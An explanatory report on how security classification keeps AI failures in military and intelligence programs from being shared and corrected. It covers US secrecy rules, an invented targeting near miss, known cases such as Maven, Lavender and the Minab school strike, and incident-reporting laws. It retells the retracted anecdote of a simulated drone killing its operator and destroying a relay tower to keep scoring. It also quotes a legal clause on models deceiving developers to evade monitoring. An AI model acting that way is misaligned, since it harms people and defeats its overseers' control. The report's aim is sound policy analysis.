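# Classification as a barrier to learning from AI failures in military and intelligence programs

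## What does classification do to information about a failure?

Classification is a government's restriction of information to people who hold a security clearance and have a need to know it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it to keep plans, weapons and sources secret from adversaries. It also covers much of what goes wrong in security programs, which are military or intelligence programs whose work is wholly or partly classified. Some of these programs now use the same families of AI models that companies sell to the public. An engineer who finds a fault in a classified system may therefore know something that many outside users need, and may have no lawful way to tell them.

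### The American rules

Lauren Harper's essay *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) describes a US classification system that rests almost entirely on executive orders. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under a 1954 statute. The order still in force at that date was Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Under the order, officials may mark information Confidential if they reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt about whether to classify something should leave it unclassified.

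Few people have the authority to classify something for the first time, which is called original classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, a part of the National Archives that inspects how agencies handle secrets, counted 1,661 such officials in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). Other people with clearances classify derivatively, which means they carry over the markings of whatever they quote or summarise, or follow a classification guide, a document that lists which facts about a program are secret and at what level. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to Harper's essay.

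The person who writes up a software fault seldom decides whether the fault is secret. Any part of the write-up that quotes a Secret document is also Secret, and so is the description of the fault if the classification guide lists the system's weaknesses as Secret. Obama's executive order allows classification of "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security, and a fault in a targeting model clearly fits that phrase. Classification usually lasts ten years, or up to 25 if the classifying official judges the subject sensitive enough.

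A clearance alone gives access to very little of this material. The holder must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, which means that someone with authority over the information has judged that the person needs it for an official task. Compartments restrict access further, to a named group of cleared people. Intelligence agencies use them to protect sources and methods. Special access programs similarly protect other sensitive work, such as new weapons, with tighter access rules than the Secret or Top Secret level would normally require. As a result, two analysts with the same clearance can work in the same building and encounter the same fault without either learning that the other has seen it.

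The non-disclosure agreement still applies after a person leaves the job. Many former officials, especially from the intelligence agencies, must also submit their manuscripts for pre-publication review, and their former employer removes whatever it considers classified. In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern form of that privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash sought the Air Force's accident report. The Court let the Air Force withhold it.

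Even unclassified material can be hard to get. Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is unclassified information that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Agencies cannot refuse a Freedom of Information Act request just because a record is CUI; as a Fort Worth Star-Telegram editorial explained, officials must still cite one of the act's exemptions. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* reports that the Pentagon asked Congress in July 2026 to change this. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes the proposal's three-part test for withholding a record: it is CUI, it is "national security information", and the secretary of defense has determined in writing that the harm of disclosure outweighs the public interest. A fault report with every secret removed might well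 meet that test and be withheld.

### The ban on hiding mistakes

Section 1.7 of Obama's order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment to a person or an agency.

But section 1.7 bans only classifying with a bad motive. A report on a model's blunder will nearly always contain something that an official can classify for a legitimate reason, such as the target, the sensor or the weakness itself. The embarrassing part is then withheld along with the rest, and nobody has broken the rule. To show a bad motive, a critic would normally need to see the document, and under section 1.8 only "authorized holders" of the information may challenge its classification. They are supposed to be protected from retribution and able to appeal to an interagency panel. In fiscal year 2024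 that panel received one such appeal, from someone at the National Security Agency, and sided with the agency, though it ordered more precise marking of the document's parts. The Information Security Oversight Office, which reported that case, also found that one agency's training for derivative classifiers lacked some of the required material on section 1.7, so some of the people applying the markings may not know the ban well.

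Goitein (2023), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told a Senate committee that officials face harsh penalties for failing to protect information that later proves sensitive, but that nobody has ever faced serious consequences for classifying too much. A Brennan Center report on why overclassification occurs lists the concealment of misconduct or incompetence among the causes, along with fear of repercussions and the other demands on classifiers' time. Fear and time pressure could keep a failure report classified without anyone intending a cover-up.

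Insiders have guessed that about half or more of classified information should not be secret. Government Executive's *Agencies misuse classification authority, managers say* (2004) reports estimates from a House subcommittee hearing that August. Carol Haave, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said 50 percent. J. William Leonard, who then ran the Information Security Oversight Office, said "almost even beyond 50-50", and the subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, mentioned estimates as high as 90 percent. *How Much Overclassification?* (2005), a list of such figures for the same subcommittee, adds 75 percent from Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission.

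The list also has one number that rests on decisions about actual documents. Leonard testified that the appeals panel overrode agencies, wholly or partly, about 60 percent of the time. The panel's recent record looks similar: in fiscal year 2024 it released 20 of 33 documents in full and six more in part, by the Information Security Oversight Office's count. Two things should lower confidence in that rate as a measure of the whole system. People appeal over documents that they already suspect an agency of wrongly withholding, and the 20 released documents made up only 140 of the 436 pages under review. (The office also found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents it inspected that year. That is a different measure, since the commonest error was a missing list of sources.)

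Recent official statements give no percentage. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes overclassification as chronic and as an obstacle to sharing intelligence quickly. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to manage classification in an October 2026 memo, which blamed the Pentagon's procedures for "incorrect classifications" and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". "About half" is a fair report of what two well-placed officials believed in 2004, and nobody has produced a better figure since. None of these estimates is specific to failure reports, which could be overclassified more or less often than average.

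Declassification appeals are too slow for software. In fiscal year 2024, the panel decided 14 appeals and closed 44 others, while about 1,200 were waiting. Two of the decided appeals were numbered 2014-030 and 2015-002, which suggests they had waited nine or ten years.

### One invented failure, in five steps

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or malfunction causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

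Suppose a language model on a Secret network condenses intelligence reports into a list of proposed strike sites. It receives two reports about one building. The older describes an arms depot, and the newer adds that a clinic has moved in. The model merges them and lists the building as an arms depot, with the newer report's date. An analyst happens to remember the clinic and crosses out the entry, so the error is a near miss and no one dies.

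The fault is in how the model handles conflicting documents. The company behind it has also sold it to a group of hospitals, which use it to summarize patient records. The model can just as easily put this week's date on last year's dose. This is a shared flaw, meaning a fault present in several deployments because they use the same model, training method or design.

To learn from the near miss, people have to detect it, record it, analyse its cause, share what they found and change something. The table shows how far through these steps each of three audiences can get, and which rule stops them.

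| Step | The program itself | Other cleared programs | People without clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Possible, though need to know limits how many people look | Only if the fault shows in their own copy | Only if the fault shows in an unclassified copy |
| Record | Possible, on the classified network | Need to know and compartments keep the record from them | Classification keeps the record from them |
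| Analyse | Possible, if engineers who know the model hold clearances | Need to know and compartments keep back the evidence | Classification keeps back inputs and outputs |
| Share | Possible among people with access | Requires a need-to-know decision and sometimes admission to a compartment | Classification and non-disclosure agreements; later, pre-publication review and the state secrets privilege; CUI rules for unclassified remnants |
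| Change | Possible | Depends on sharing, or on finding the fault again | Depends on sharing, or on finding the fault again |

The analyst writes a note on the classified network. The parts that quote the two reports take on their Secret marking. The hospitals need only one sentence from the note, the statement that the model can attach a new date to old content. That sentence reveals nothing about the building or the war, but it is also Secret if the program's classification guide lists weaknesses of the targeting system as Secret.

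Analysis is hard even inside the program, because the cause is in the model and the people who understand the model best work for the company, where (in this story) few hold clearances. If one of them can come in and reproduce the error, the program may get the model fixed. If not, it can still order its staff to check by hand every site with more than one report behind it, which would keep the error from recurring but wouldn't explain it. Either response is internal learning, meaning that the program corrects a fault that appeared in its own work. Classification slows internal learning but doesn't prevent it.

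A second program, at another agency, might use the same model to summarize shipping reports. Its staff hold the same clearances as the analyst, but they can't ask for a note they don't know exists. Someone in the first program has to think of them, decide that they need to know and, if the note is in a compartment, arrange for them to be admitted, which busy people may well not get around to doing.

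The hospitals are in the worst position. The company's cleared engineer knows about the fault and may work near the team that maintains the commercial model, but the engineer's non-disclosure agreement covers even informal conversations. Perhaps the engineer could suggest that the team test the model on harmless conflicting documents, but that hint might itself disclose something classified, depending on the wording of the guide. A cautious engineer would ask a security officer first, or say nothing.

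Outsiders might still find the flaw on their own. They could use replication, in which people independent of the original testers repeat a test, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail so that someone can fix its faults. Researchers without clearance can do both with the commercial copy, but not with the classified system, which has its own instructions, data and connected software. Nobody has told them to test with conflicting documents, either. If the hospitals, the company or the shipping program fix the fault, that is outside correction, the correction of the same fault by other programs, developers, regulators or countries. The near miss counts as a warning sign only if it led one of them to make the change.

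### How frontier models reached classified networks

The hypothetical hospitals use the same model as a targeting staff, which only recently became possible. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, entered American defence work largely through commercial contracts. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a secure but unclassified platform for such models.

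The Pentagon at first depended on one company's model, Anthropic's Claude, for classified work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran campaign. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

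By then the department and Anthropic had fallen out. The company wanted its contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of American citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision still before the courts in September. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models.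 *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven had switched months earlier and that Michael expected to finish by the end of that month.

More vendors mean more models to check for faults, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity to match. They also point to a June 2026 presidential memorandum that requires the department to deploy new models within a month. The memorandum made assurance (roughly, establishing that a system is reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars but named no office to do it.

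The Pentagon may also make its models less like the public ones. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that in March 2026 the department was planning to let companies train models on classified data, which the models could previously read but not learn from. Training would take place in accredited data centres. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. A model trained this way could hold secrets in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the government could hardly lend a copy to an uncleared tester. It would also be harder to tell whether the public models shared a fault, because the cause might lie in either the original commercial model or the secret training, and only people with access to both could find out which.

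On classified networks, the people who notice an AI system's early failures may not be allowed to tell the people who could correct them. Yet many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI assume that people will notice early failures and correct them before a worse one occurs.

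## Which AI failures in security programs are publicly known, and how did they come out?

Only a handful of AI failures in security programs are publicly known. A few came out because machines crashed or people died in public view. Officials mentioned some accuracy figures in passing, and anonymous insiders described most of the rest to journalists. None of the programs has published the test data or system logs that outsiders would need to check these accounts.

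### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system that the US Army took to Iraq in 2003 did not use machine learning, but it was an automated forerunner of systems that do. Its software sorted the objects on its radar into aircraft and missiles, and the crew had perhaps a minute to act on the result. (Critics had already disputed how well it worked in the 1991 Gulf War.)

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired at it. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

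In May 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado loss, which is the source of much of the public technical detail. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they had to cover many types in use around the world. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained the battery's crew to engage early and to trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited a little longer to fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

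The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, released a short unclassified summary of its Patriot review in January 2005. The board credited Patriot with engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It also blamed the shootdowns partly on a largely automatic operating procedure and recommended more operator control. About 60 Patriot units had operated alongside 41,000 coalition flights. The software could have misclassified a friendly aircraft on millions of occasions, so even a tiny error rate could kill someone. The identification signals had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing them.

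Two of the dead were British, so the British government had its own reasons to investigate, and the Pentagon could not decide alone what became public. This is partly why outsiders know as much as they do.

### Accuracy figures without the tests

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, spoke at a public event about an experimental target-recognition model, and Patrick Tucker reported his remarks in Defense One. The model had been trained on images of a single missile from a sensor viewing it at an angle. It was then given images of several missiles from a different sensor, looking almost straight down. The model was right about 25 percent of the time and, in Simpson's words, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Simpson attributed the errors to the training data.

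The 90 percent might be the model's average confidence in its answers, or the share of answers about which it was confident. On either reading, an operator who relied on the model's confidence would have accepted mostly wrong answers. Simpson's description of the cause is more useful than his numbers, because many kinds of models fail when images differ from their training images, and a civilian developer could act on that description. But Tucker's report doesn't name the model or give the size of the test.

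The best-known figures concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to develop software that finds objects in drone footage. The project grew into the Maven Smart System. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent.

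Those percentages don't show whether Maven was worth using. Software can scan far more images than a person, so it might find more real targets in a day even with a lower success rate, but it might also produce far more false alarms. To judge, an outsider would need to know how often the software missed an object, how often it reported one that wasn't there, and what the analysts did with its output. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error and doesn't show what the analysts did.

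For years the military did not say which strikes involved Maven, so the public could not judge the system by the results of those strikes. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. According to Airwars, a group that counts civilian casualties, this was the first such public statement about individual strikes.

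Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined Maven's early years and found no evidence for its advocates' claim that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The version for Airwars, *Maven's dawn*, looks at early use in Somalia, where civilian harm increased. The increase counts against the claim of greater precision, but it is weak evidence that Maven caused the deaths. The Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began, and that change alone could have produced the same increase.

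### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system became known through six intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published his investigation in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The officers described a machine-learning system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

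According to these officers, the army had staff check a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time. The army then approved its output for wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The sources said Lavender's mistakes included marking police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a name or nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was male.

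The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is merely a database for cross-referencing intelligence, whose results analysts must verify independently. The two versions partly overlap, since a system that cross-references sources could also produce a score, but they conflict on what people had to do with its output. The magazine's version is hard to dismiss because six sources agree on a number of details, but nobody has published the sample, the scores or the rules for using them.

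If the officers are right, the army measured Lavender's error rate and decided it was acceptable, so the people running the system may not have thought there was an incident to report.

### Drone boats and falling drones

By contrast, several American failures in 2025 took place outdoors. That August, Reuters reported that during a Navy test off California the month before, one autonomous boat had stalled and another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters obtained video of the collision. In a separate accident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters' sources attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. The Navy paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the software.

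In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported failures at Anduril, an American company that makes autonomous weapons and Lattice, the software that controls them. The OECD incident database entry *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* collects the coverage. During a Navy exercise in May, more than a dozen boats running Lattice stopped responding, endangering other vessels, and a military report warned that people could die if the faults were not corrected. Two of the company's Altius drones crashed in tests, one after plunging 8,000 feet. An accident with a counter-drone system started a fire. Ukrainian forces stopped using the Altius after it crashed and proved vulnerable to jamming. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development.

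That reply is partly reasonable, since companies test weapons to find faults. It is also unclear how many of these were AI failures. A drone may crash because its navigation model erred, but also because a control surface broke or it lost its radio link. The database's AI-generated text repeatedly describes the crashes as AI malfunctions because the drones are AI systems, which doesn't follow. The news reports describe what observers saw the machines do, with much less about the causes.

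### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian sources have given higher totals, up to 182.

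The American role came out through journalists and amateur investigators. NPR was the first news organisation to report that the strike seemed to be part of a precision attack (Michigan Public, 2026). On 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. A day later, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

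By 12 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) could cite press reports of a preliminary military finding that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Defense One (2026), the school building had once been part of the naval base next door but had been fenced off since some time between 2013 and 2016.

Official statements were much slower and vaguer. Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". Lotz (2026) reports in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the US government had still not claimed responsibility in mid-September and had not answered the UN mission's requests for information and meetings. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe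 that the United States carried out the strike and had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

Few who have looked into the strike now dispute that an old record was its root cause. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, which others missed. It also reports that the military's databases did not share data with each other.

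AI's role in the Minab school strike is much less certain. Officials have described in general terms what the Maven Smart System did in the war, but they have said almost nothing about Minab. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven merged radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture of the battlefield and proposed which unit should strike a target and how. When reporters asked in March whether AI had a role in the school strike, Central Command declined to comment because of the pending investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

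Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who said that the compound had probably been on a target list that Central Command maintained over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. On this view, more AI might have prevented the deaths, since a comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, would have revealed a school. Some of this is inference, since the sources described how such a target would usually get on the list. They also did not know whether anyone had asked for an image comparison before the strike.

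Bloomberg's account, which EconoTimes summarised in October, came from people involved in the internal review. They agreed that the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and added that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

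Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than the March reports because its sources were closer to the review, though they are anonymous and the findings remain secret. If they are right, people created the false record, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and people acted on it. It is harder to say whether speed mattered. Defense One argued that Maven let targeting move faster than people could check each step. That may well be true, but the record had been wrong for about a decade, and apparently nobody had corrected it in the slower years before the war. Maven's log of its recommendations and a record of how long anyone looked at this site would help answer the question, but the Pentagon has released neither.

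The inquiry's findings reached Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the later delay to the need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported members of Congress calling for publication on 13 July. In October Representative Jason Crow asked the defense secretary for a release date by the 26th. According to Bloomberg, senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November. As of 23 October the Pentagon had announced no date. If Bloomberg was right, the timing had more to do with politics than with protecting sources. The ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment would not prevent such a delay, because it doesn't cover release dates.

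The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a second-hand summary that also relies on Bloomberg, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened its reviews of planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an outdated record can remain until a person changes it. These changes look like real internal learning, but the reasons available to outsiders come from anonymous sources.

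### The drone that turned on its operator

Outsiders sometimes can't establish whether a failure took place at all. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, when the drone's human operator forbade a strike, the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. When it was told not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

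The society published his remarks, and the story spread around the world within days. An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

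The denial is probably true. Hamilton's retraction supports it, and so does the story's close resemblance to a textbook example of a badly specified goal. But the Air Force could not easily prove the denial to skeptics. It runs some simulations inside compartments, and a spokeswoman outside a compartment might not know what happened there. The Air Force also could not open its code and logs to visitors, as a university accused of the same thing could. Some people still repeat the story as fact.

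### Outside the United States and Israel

Very little is public about AI failures in other countries' security programs. Some of the frankest remarks come from Ukraine, where developers discuss their weapons with the press. Matviyuk, of the drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting would catch less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Matviyuk was giving a designer's reason for leaving the feature out, not reporting an incident.

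The other candidates are all doubtful. In 2007 an automated anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla. Early speculation was that the software had failed, but the government later pointed to a mechanical fault. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not describe a malfunction and left unclear whether the drones had selected any targets themselves. In October 2024 a Russian jet shot down one of Russia's own S-70 drones over eastern Ukraine, apparently after its operators lost control of it. Moscow offered no explanation at the time, so the loss of control could have been caused by anything from jamming to a software fault. There are practically no publicly known cases from China to assess.

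The United States and Israel have active national security reporters, and the US Congress can also press for answers. Both countries have also used AI systems heavily in recent wars. Their publicly known failures therefore don't show that their AI fails more often than other countries' AI.

### What reaches the incident databases

| Case | What went wrong | How it came out | Delay | Technical detail released | Known changes |
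|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Patriot units shot down two allied jets | Visible losses, then British and American inquiries | Summaries after 14 and 21 months | Main causes, in summary | Advisers urged more operator control |
| Air Force target recognition, 2021 | About 25% accuracy with 90% confidence | A general's public remark | Unknown; no test date | Change of sensor and angle | None announced |
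| Project Maven, 2024 figures | About 60% accuracy, against 84% for analysts | Pentagon data in the press | Unknown | Percentages only | None tied to the figures |
| Lavender | About 10% of sampled names wrong, according to officers | Six intelligence officers spoke to a journalist | About six months | Types of error, no data; army disputes the account | None announced |
| Navy drone boats, 2025 | Boats stalled or collided | Video, insiders and a military report reached the press | One to six months | Events described, causes barely | Navy paused a software contract |
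| Anduril drones, 2025 | Crashes in tests and in Ukraine | Press investigations | Varied | Little on causes | Ukrainian forces stopped using the Altius |
| Minab, 2026 | Military treated a school as a base; Maven reportedly recommended it | Video, journalists, leaks from the inquiry | US role within about two weeks; findings unpublished at 23 October | Outdated data; AI's role only through leaks | Maven upgrades and stricter reviews, according to press reports |
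| Simulated rogue drone, 2023 | Probably nothing | A colonel's talk, which he then retracted | Days | None | None |

Journalists contributed to nearly every row, and the main AI incident databases also depend on them. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. McGregor modelled it partly on aviation databases, which combine investigators' findings with data from the aircraft, but the AI database has no such investigators to draw on. McGregor noted that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging, more sensational or both.

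The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that uses AI to write entries from news stories. Its Anduril entry lists 31 articles published within six days, but most of them retell the Reuters and Wall Street Journal reports, so counting articles would badly overestimate the amount of independent evidence. The monitor filed one website's copy of the Reuters story as a hazard and another's as an incident.

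The database can also name a cause before it has been established. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated 13 March, states as fact that Maven's recommendations contributed to the Minab attack. Bloomberg's later account supports a similar claim, but in March the inquiry was still open and the military would not say whether AI had been involved. Five days after the OECD entry, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts.

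The larger distortion comes from what these databases leave out. People can see a boat stall during an exercise, and outsiders can identify a missile from photographs of its fragments. In the invented example, the near miss with the clinic left only a note on a classified network, where neither database could have found it. A wrong summary that an analyst believed might not leave even a note, because its readers would not know it was wrong. The table includes no errors by language models in intelligence analysis, although the Pentagon has used such models on classified networks to summarise documents.

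A calculation with made-up rates illustrates how little that absence means. Suppose the press reports half of all physical failures but only one in a hundred analytical errors. If there were 20 physical failures and 50 analytical errors, a database would contain about ten physical failures, and there would be about a 60 percent chance that it contained no analytical errors. If it contained none, a reader could easily conclude that the analysis was fine.

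## Do the rules on reporting AI incidents reach classified systems?

Journalists uncovered most of the failures that outsiders know about. A legal duty to report would be a more dependable source, but as of autumn 2026, no reporting law in the European Union or the United States clearly requires anyone to tell people outside government about a fault in a classified AI system. Several bills before Congress would bring more reports into the Pentagon but contain very little about sharing lessons outside it.

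Secrecy accounts for only part of this. Most of the rules cover severe harm, so an error that someone catches in time usually goes unreported in civilian life too.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 73, applies to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, which include some medical software, hiring tools and systems that help run critical infrastructure. The company must report a serious incident, but not a near miss, to the regulator in the country where the incident happened. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), an incident is serious if it leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company has two days to report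 a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, will therefore have little effect before those dates.

The EU AI Act's rules on reporting incidents will not cover exclusively military systems, because Article 2(3) excludes any AI system supplied or used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its operator, so a private contractor running a targeting system is exempt just as an army is. But according to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both civilian and military purposes stays under the Act, and a military system comes under it if, for example, the police borrow it for ordinary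 law enforcement.

Article 55 is harder to interpret. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These companies must keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. (A voluntary code of practice, which most of the large American developers have signed, turns this into deadlines close to those of Article 73, including ten days for a death.)

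But the exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems, and the Act distinguishes systems from models. A model is a component, and a system is whatever someone builds around it. Suppose a company sells a model across Europe and also supplies it to a defence ministry for use in a targeting system, where the model contributes to a wrongful death. The targeting system is clearly outside the Act, but the model is still on the EU market, and Article 55 has no exception for incidents that occur in military use.

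The text of the Act seems to slightly favor requiring a report, because the legislators excluded systems and could easily have excluded models too. The company would argue that the Act defines a serious incident as something that happens with an AI system, so an excluded system can't produce a reportable incident. It could add that Article 2(3) leaves the member states' national security powers untouched. Both readings are defensible, and the question has apparently never reached a court.

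Which reading is right may not matter much in practice. The EU's treaties allow a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and the company's cleared staff would break secrecy law by handing over the details. A company could perhaps send the AI Office a report that described the fault but left out the deployment. The case for requiring a report is weaker still if the model was retrained on classified data, because it might then count as a different model that nobody placed on the market.

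### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

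The definition is narrow. Sidhu and colleagues list what it covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

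Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet hurt anyone. If a model puts a new date on an old record, the incident fits none of these descriptions, even if it causes a death.

SB 53 has no general exemption for classified models, and a company with Pentagon contracts still counts as a frontier developer. But two clauses exclude most military cases. The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the "lawful activity of the federal government", so it doesn't cover deaths in a lawful American military operation. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a developer. The Pentagon could therefore probably prevent a report to California by putting a secrecy clause in the contract.

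A more basic difficulty affects every rule that puts the duty to report on the developer. The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, but the developer may see very little of what its model does on a classified network. With a commercial service, it can run automated monitors and read customer complaints. Complaints are an important source. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. On a classified network the developer may lose both sources, and it breaks no law by not reporting incidents it never discovers.

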